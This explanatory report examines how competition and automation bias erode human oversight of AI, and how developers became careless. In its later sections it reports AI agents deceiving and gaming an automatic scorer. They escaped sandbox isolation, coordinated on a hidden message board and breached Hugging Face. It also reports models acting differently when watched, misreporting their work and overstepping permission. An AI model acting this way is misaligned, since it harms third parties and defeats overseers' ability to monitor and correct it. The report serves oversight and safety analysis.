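*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens when the AI is wrong. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on tasks such as spotting a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan. Without help, groups of three that went with their most common answer were right 62.5 per cent of the time. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from an AI model. In another, the AI split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

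| | Without AI help | With candidate answers | With the question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the first model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions the second model got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became more likely to be right where the AI was right and much less likely to be right where it was wrong. That is bad for oversight, because a human check adds most when it catches something the AI has missed. People also identified a smaller share of detailed unsafe plans, down from about 90 per cent to 81 or 85 per cent, depending on the type of help. Shi and colleagues caution that they can't be sure the help itself caused these differences. The help was very useful on some tasks, and accuracy on questions about bias rose by more than 30 percentage points.

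Their results also show that people could add a lot to AI oversight, but not simply by being put beside a model. Unaided people were right and one of the models was wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for the model alone. None of the methods that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between people and AI came close to 78 per cent on average.

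Better incentives may not solve the problem either. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants, in which Walter Quattrociocchi and two colleagues gave people deliberately wrong AI hints on hard questions. Participants could always say they didn't know, but with the hints they did so far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

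### Losing the skill to check

Expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the aid.

People can also lose a skill when they stop practising it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for finding growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the tool, the share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

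A researcher who joins an AI company after its agents have taken over experimental design may never learn to do it, whereas a doctor who once examined patients unaided at least knows what the job involves. Anthropic has already acknowledged that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", as Pistillo and colleagues point out. They expect review to become harder as agents move from carrying out experiments to choosing priorities, because people may then lose track of the research's goals.

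### What Apollo wants companies to report

Pistillo and colleagues want governments to see how far each company has gone. They propose that the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence set up a task force to write a reporting standard, starting with the following measures.

| What agents are taking over | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Review | The share of deliberately planted faults that both AI monitors and people miss |
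| Review | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy |
| Direction-setting | How autonomously agents do each type of task, and any line of research in which they lead every task |
| Direction-setting | The computing power, training runs and evaluations that agents can use without approval |
| Authorisation | Which decisions only people may make |
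| Authorisation | The share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject |
| Authorisation | Any case in which an agent made a decision that the company had reserved for people |

Tests with planted faults are the most useful of these because they measure whether people can object, not just whether they are present. Airport security offers a precedent: the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues concede that such tests probably overstate how well people do in ordinary work, since reviewers behave differently if they suspect a test.

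Companies would report the results to the government or publish them, and independent assessors would check them. Longer delays between flagging a problem and fixing it could be a warning sign to officials that reviewers were losing control of an incident. But a reporting standard would only reveal the erosion, not prevent it. A company could disclose that its staff missed half of the planted faults and carry on as before unless somebody had the power to stop it.

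### Gradual disempowerment

Similar pressures could act on whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. People influence these institutions partly through votes and purchases, and partly because the institutions need them. A government that depends on workers for taxes and on soldiers for security has reason to keep both fairly content. If AI supplied the revenue and the security, the government would have less reason to do so, even if every citizen kept the right to vote.

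Competition drives the erosion of human oversight. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better loses business, and a state that forbids replacing them may fall behind its rivals. The loss of oversight in one area can then spread to others. For example, firms that have replaced their workers may spend some of the profits lobbying against limits on replacing more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade while people and institutions still deliberated at their usual speed. In the two years a parliament might take to pass a law, the world would change as much as it once did in twenty. The parliament could fall far behind, or it could ask AI to draft the law and spend less time reading it.

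Even if AI systems faithfully served people and warned them that they were losing influence, people could stop the process only by acting together, because a firm that stopped alone would lose out to its rivals. If the systems remained faithful to their owners, though, the outcome might be better described as a small group of people gaining power over everyone else than as humanity losing power to AI.

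There isn't yet much evidence that people are delegating important decisions on this scale. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define AI delegation as adopting an AI's answer in a consequential decision with little independent checking or thought, which excludes asking a chatbot for background information. Most of the studies they cite measure willingness to use AI or self-reported use, not what people do when a decision matters. AI advice can also give people access to expertise they couldn't otherwise afford, which could increase their influence.

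How much these steps matter depends partly on whether people can reverse them. A company that drops a review step can restore it the next day if it still employs people who know how to do the review. After several years, it may have to train new reviewers first, while competitors continue without the review. A ministry that has replaced its analysts may also have to train new ones, and it may have nobody left who can judge whether the AI's work is good enough.

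## Have AI companies loosened safeguards because of competition?

Competition has loosened a safeguard if a company weakened a practice or commitment because of its rivals' conduct and no other explanation fits better. The reason is usually the hardest part to establish. A company may drop a test because a rival is about to release a model, or because the test never found anything. The company's own explanation is evidence, but it may blame rivals as an excuse, or give a technical reason when it also had a deadline to meet.

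A company can also withdraw a promise without changing what it does now. If it drops a promise to stop at some future danger point, its present safeguards may be as strong as before, and the change matters only if the company reaches that point.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped the unconditional form of that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

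Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The old rules applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and more careful ones would no longer be able to study safety. The policy therefore recommends safety measures to the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

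In an appendix, Anthropic sets out when it will still delay. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
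| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | Safety at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it reaches their standard |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for an ordinary race, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. Its promise to match competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it.

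Such a promise can still be useful, because two careful developers may stay careful if they trust each other, as in the middle range of the two-developer game. Anthropic hopes that these commitments will help to avoid "an inadvertent 'race to the bottom' on safety". But its standard of proof weakens them, because the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. If it needs strong evidence before it will wait, uncertainty about a rival is a reason to go ahead.

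Competition was only one of the reasons. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) says that its danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials finish after more powerful models have appeared. The company also says that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements on its own. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

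These reasons explain why Anthropic stopped writing fixed lists of safeguards for future models. They explain less well why it dropped its promise to pause, because a company that can't build an adequate safeguard, or can't tell whether it needs one, could wait. Anthropic objects to waiting because of what its rivals would do in the meantime, so this is a clear case of competition leading a company to weaken a promise.

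There is little sign that the new version weakened Anthropic's safeguards at the time. The company wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it committed to maintaining or improving its existing protections against misuse. It also began publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Outsiders now get more information about what Anthropic does, but they have a weaker promise to hold it to.

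The old promise was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could always rewrite the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might lower its requirements if other developers ignored similar ones. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions in the little over four months after version 3.0.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, a 2025 change to the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the level of risk had changed, and that it would announce any adjustment publicly.

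Here too the company gives rivals' conduct as the reason, so the clause is good evidence that competition has weakened a promise. But the clause only permits OpenAI to relax a requirement, and isn't evidence that it has done so.

The clause has a reasonable defence when the danger is misuse. If a rival's chatbot will already help someone make a weapon, strict refusals by OpenAI's chatbot may prevent little harm, since that person will use the rival's. The defence is much weaker for an AGI that might escape its developer's control, because a second unsafe system adds its own chance of escape, whether or not the first one escapes.

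The two companies' policies could also interact. If a third developer releases a dangerous system with no safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors lapses because they are no longer all careful. Both companies could then loosen their safeguards without breaking their own rules, and each could cite the other, as well as the third developer, as a reason. They might both have stayed careful if they had faced only each other.

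### Changes with a weaker link to competition

Anthropic has weakened other commitments without mentioning its rivals. In October 2024, it doubled the maximum interval between full sets of safety tests from three months to six, counting a model's accumulated improvements. Anthropic explains in its list of changes that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That is plausible, since a rushed test can miss what a longer one would find. Fewer tests would also help a company move faster, but the explanation doesn't show that this was the motive.

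In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safeguards, by the time its models needed the third. It dropped that requirement in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped into levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 that May under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to later revisions.

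On 14 May, Anthropic also decided that its third level of security did not need to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

The timing is suspicious, because a company that can't meet a standard before a release has a motive to lower it. But a company without rivals may also want to keep a release date. Anthropic also tightened other safeguards that month, adding filters against help with chemical and biological weapons because it wasn't sure the new model was safe without them. Both changes weakened a commitment, but nobody has shown that competition was the reason.

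OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours says that the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested. It wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

This could mean that OpenAI lowered its standards under pressure. But when models recognise tests, the evidence becomes weaker even if the company's standards stay the same. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether OpenAI had previously held back a model after such an inconclusive result, or would have held back Astra if no competitor had been close.

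### OpenAI stops some of its training

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had shown it was willing to slow down. In August 2026, it paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to models that OpenAI was preparing for release, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold but continued with smaller ones. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had also shifted resources towards safety.

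PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes an OpenAI post about the pause: "We wanted to take the time necessary to meet those standards." OpenAI said it acted when it did because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and because early results suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. The pause was therefore partly a response to harm and partly a precaution against a danger OpenAI had measured before release.

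OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. This time, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The company later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). The pause probably did set OpenAI back, but without a figure, outsiders can't tell how much it was willing to lose.

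A shortage of computers may have made the September pause cheaper for OpenAI, because computers that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had temporarily stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But demand for Astra can't explain the August pause, because OpenAI hadn't released it yet.

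In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the pause didn't cover. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

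OpenAI found these faults in internal tests and acted before the model could harm the public. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Few customers want an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misleads them about it. OpenAI also lost relatively little by skipping the release, since Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to build future models on the same base. The decision shows that safety tests can stop a release, but not that they would stop a dangerous model that was still safe enough to sell.

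### Anthropic delays a model by six weeks

Anthropic's restraint in the summer also followed an accident. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. At the end of August, it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

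Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, went further that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets outsiders observe Anthropic but doesn't slow it down. Slowing down depended on agreements with other companies and governments.

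Two months later, Anthropic did slow down without an agreement. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several voluntary measures and proposed legislation. Anthropic would delay pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic would use the time to protect its models from theft and make their behaviour more reliable. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

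Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while it finished testing. Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. That makes it the clearest example of a company showing restraint before harm occurred, although it followed a summer of incidents at Anthropic and other companies. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

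How much of its lead Anthropic gave up depends on how far ahead it was. Amodei described six weeks as substantial, because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of the gap with China. These are upper estimates, since Anthropic continued smaller research projects and some of its security work would probably have been necessary anyway.

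A lead may also have made the delay possible. In September, thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear edge with its strongest models and could hold back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead allows the strongest team to be safer. The delay also fits Anthropic's new policy, in which the company promises to wait only when it is well ahead or its competitors are careful. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

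Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new, more capable model to help build its successor. This gives researchers time to examine the model before it can influence the next one, the stage that most worries Pistillo and colleagues. But Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Anthropic's shorter voluntary wait is roughly what one would expect if caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors must wait too.

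### Did rivals follow?

Companies have copied each other's safety policies. Anthropic says that within a few months of its first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and that some companies introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons.

After Amodei's September essay, Altman said that OpenAI would let in evaluators too, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that the companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

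The companies haven't matched each other's delays as readily. Days before Amodei's first essay, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with other companies, but acknowledged that some might refuse. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) notes that he rejected a public call for a pause in 2023. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic could respond by releasing no new top models until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

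Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Anthropic's delay within hours by publishing an essay with a similar message, though 凤凰网 found it less specific than Amodei's. They wanted common safety standards, partly so that more cautious companies wouldn't be at a competitive disadvantage. They cited the September pause as proof of their own caution. As of 1 December, it was too early to know whether OpenAI or anyone else would respond to Anthropic with a new delay.

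Companies paused several times in four months, and each described a problem with its own systems or preparations. None said it was stopping because a rival had stopped, so the reasons they gave don't support the idea that they were taking turns to slow down.

### What 272 experts expected

AI experts regard competition as one of the most serious sources of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds. Between rounds, they saw each other's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. This method lets persuasive arguments spread without giving extra weight to famous experts.

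The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, including "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The researchers first asked them to assume business as usual, meaning that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks.

Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic harm), level with dangerous AI capabilities at the top of the list. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of leading to catastrophic harm (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6), compared with 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

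A catastrophe in this study could be much smaller than losing control of an AGI. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The researchers warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and they describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

The experts were more optimistic when the researchers asked them to assume that people took practical steps to reduce the risks. They still gave five of the 24 risks, including dangerous capabilities, more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Competitive dynamics wasn't among the five, so their average estimate for it must have fallen from 16.6 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent. They apparently believed that such steps would reduce the dangers of competition.

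The survey included no question about whether any company had already loosened a safeguard, and the experts finished it before Anthropic's February rewrite and the pauses that followed. Its results support the view that competition could lead to serious harm, but they don't show what caused a particular policy change.

### Is the pressure decisive?

Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, presents the case that commercial pressure will always override safety. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and developers have to earn that money back by staying ahead of competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and they would need better and better models to justify those valuations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he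 doesn't believe AI can be scaled up safely. He also said that employees at the companies keep discussing among themselves whether to stop.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within a week of Mills's article, which appeared on 22 September, and Anthropic announced its delay after becoming a public company with shareholders to satisfy. So competitive pressure doesn't always keep companies from stopping, at least for a few weeks, but it may limit how long they are willing to stop. The pauses with a stated length lasted from two weeks to about six, and Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a lead or its competitors are careful. But the pauses could also have been short because the problems didn't take long to fix.

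A more cynical explanation is that talk of safety is good for business. Alberto mentions the suspicion that Amodei's September essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* also discusses the essay alongside Anthropic's planned stock market listing, worth over two trillion dollars. If reassuring investors had been the only aim, Anthropic would have had less reason to delay training a model once it had sold the shares. It raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and announced the delay 11 days later.

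The delay may still have been good for business. Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent at the time of the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). One day's price for a newly listed company is weak evidence, and the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. But if investors do reward caution, competition for their money would help protect safeguards, though only those against dangers that investors can see and care about. Investors might also lose patience if a delay let a rival overtake the company.

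Amodei argues that companies can also compete to be safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have told them. One company could plausibly raise its rivals' standards this way, because AI researchers are scarce. Amodei accepts that this works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety is inadequate.

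The public record can't show which of these influences is stronger, because companies choose what to reveal. They have good reason to announce a pause and little reason to announce that they shortened a review or ignored a warning. Outsiders would find it hard to check even an announced pause because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

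## What makes a developer careless?

Competition is only one reason a developer might neglect known precautions. The developer might also have never heard of the danger, not believe in it, or have excellent rules that its staff don't follow. A fine that would change one developer's behaviour might not affect another's, so anyone who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know why the developer was careless.

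### Five routes to carelessness

Some developers don't know about the danger. The operators at Chernobyl, for example, didn't know that their emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction. In a large organisation, some people may know while the ones who have to act don't. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and agents reaching the internet without permission. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise that the board existed or why it mattered. They needed the warning from May to reach them, because the threat of a penalty would have done little to make them act on something they hadn't heard of.

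Other developers have heard the claim that their system is dangerous and reject it. A company might share Byrnes's prediction that language models will stop improving before they become very dangerous, but be more confident in it than he is. It might then see no point in guarding a language model against escape. Repeating the warning probably won't persuade this company, but a test might if the company had agreed beforehand which result would change its mind. If no evidence persuades it, a rule can still bind it, because it can comply without believing that its system is dangerous.

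A developer can also recognize the danger and cut corners anyway. Five people told The Indian Express, for its article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, that employees have been warning OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before late 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These complaints were mainly about spies and thieves, and OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. If the employees are right, the leaders already knew enough and needed safeguards that slowed them down less or a larger penalty for going without them.

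In other cases, the rules are good but staff don't follow them. Bruce Blair, a former US nuclear launch officer, said that before 1977 the Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros, though the Air Force later denied it. If Blair was right, an inspector would have had to try the locks, not just read the rulebook, to learn that they were almost useless. Surprise checks can reveal this kind of failure, but managers also have to find out why staff got round the rule, because people will keep getting round a rule that stops them doing their jobs.

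Finally, somebody might believe that AI ought to be free of human control. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes hypothetical people who openly help a misaligned AI because they think its goals are better than humanity's. "Careless" isn't quite the right word for them, since they might take great care over removing an AI's controls, but they wouldn't think of themselves as malicious either. A better off switch doesn't help if the person in charge of it thinks using it would be wrong. The remedy is to make sure that nobody can release a system alone.

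### When is disagreement negligent?

Whether a developer is careless depends less on how much danger it expects than on what it does about the chance that it is mistaken. A low estimate of the danger isn't negligent in itself, even if it turns out to be wrong. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that nobody could sustain a nuclear chain reaction in uranium. He was wrong, but he included control rods when he built the first reactor in 1942.

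American courts often judge negligence by a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A person who skips a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Two equally sincere developers could apply this formula and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million and would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe. A developer that puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 expects the measure to save $1 billion and should pay for it. A developer that puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 expects it to save $10 million and can reasonably refuse.

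Under the formula, though, even a sceptic may have to pay for the measure, because it is worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 50,000. If a worried expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10, a sceptic who thinks it a hundred times less likely should still pay. Courts also ask what a reasonable person would have estimated, so a developer can't excuse itself by refusing to look at the evidence. It would be fair to call a developer negligent if it skipped a measure that its own estimate justified, or avoided a test because it feared the result. But it would be unfair to call every sceptic negligent, and doing so could make sceptics less willing to take part in tests that might settle the disagreement.

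Even if a developer's estimate of the risk is honest and well informed, that doesn't settle who should decide whether to take it. The people who would bear most of the harm may think the risk is much higher, and the developer hasn't asked them.

### Accidents in complex organisations

Carelessness isn't always the fault of one person. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, and one failure leads to the next so quickly that there is little time to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered a light that would have shown operators that an important valve was closed. Perrow also warned that each new safety device is another part that can interact with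 the others.

Other researchers have studied what they call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which run hazardous systems with few disasters. Staff there constantly look for signs of failure, report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, and investigate near misses as if they had been accidents. This is encouraging, but a carrier's crew repeats much the same operation thousands of times, while an AI developer may test a new kind of model every few months, and nobody has a full theory of how any of these models works.

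Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had been finding damage to these seals since 1981, although the design didn't allow for any. But each shuttle came back safely, so they gradually began to treat the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged them to prove it was unsafe, and they couldn't.

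Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had mostly followed NASA's rules, so punishing rule-breakers wouldn't have prevented the disaster. NASA had lowered its standard so gradually over the years that hardly anyone noticed. An outsider who compared the current standard with the original one might have prevented the disaster.

AI developers can expect at least as many surprises as nuclear engineers or NASA had, because they understand their technology less well. They are unlikely to prevent every fault, so they also have to keep small failures from spreading. They could copy other dangerous industries by appointing a chief risk officer, having internal auditors report directly to the board, and paying outsiders to look for weaknesses. But a chief risk officer has little effect if the company appointed one only to satisfy a regulator and the other executives can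 ignore the advice.

Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. If each of three safeguards misses one threat in ten, all three together miss only one in a thousand. But if the same fault disables all of them, they are no better than a single safeguard.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. Instead, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

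Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would mark their answers, so that they could fool it.

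OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The dates below come from OpenAI's blog post, its technical report on the incident and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet | Security leaders still didn't know about the board in early July |
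| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the server that held the board | OpenAI took the server offline, removed the agents' access and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents built a new board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the attack |
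| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored on OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026).

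Perrow's theory fits part of this story well. The server that the agents used to communicate and escape was partly a safety measure. OpenAI installed it so that agents could get the software they needed without contacting the public internet directly. It also connected agents that were supposed to be separate, and it had faults that not even its maker knew about.

The theory explains much less about the decision on 27 June. By then, OpenAI's staff could see agents misusing the server, so they didn't have to predict it. Normalisation of deviance is one possible explanation. Researchers have been catching AI systems cheating on their tasks for at least a decade, and people who see this all the time may stop finding it alarming. This is only a guess, because OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of the early warnings when it published its account in August.

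OpenAI also had a good safeguard, monitors that read models' written reasoning, which it ran during much of its training but not during these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because it improved them during the investigation, with hindsight. Still, monitors can read an agent's reasoning without weakening the agent, so wanting to measure its full abilities was a poor reason to leave them off.

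OpenAI's training made the problem worse by unintentionally rewarding the behaviour that its security team was trying to prevent. The company found that agents had sometimes earned high scores after getting round the limits of a task. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original.

OpenAI has since locked away the model that led the attack, isolated its test systems more strictly and required monitoring whenever it tests its stronger models with access to tools. It also paused some training. The most interesting change is that responders are now expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop, much as NASA launched Challenger because nobody could prove that it was unsafe.

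Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, but they studied the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's response or its planned corrections. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR, where two of the three researchers work, has called for fuller independent investigations, The Decoder reports. These would also check whether a developer's corrections address the real causes, and could take weeks or months.

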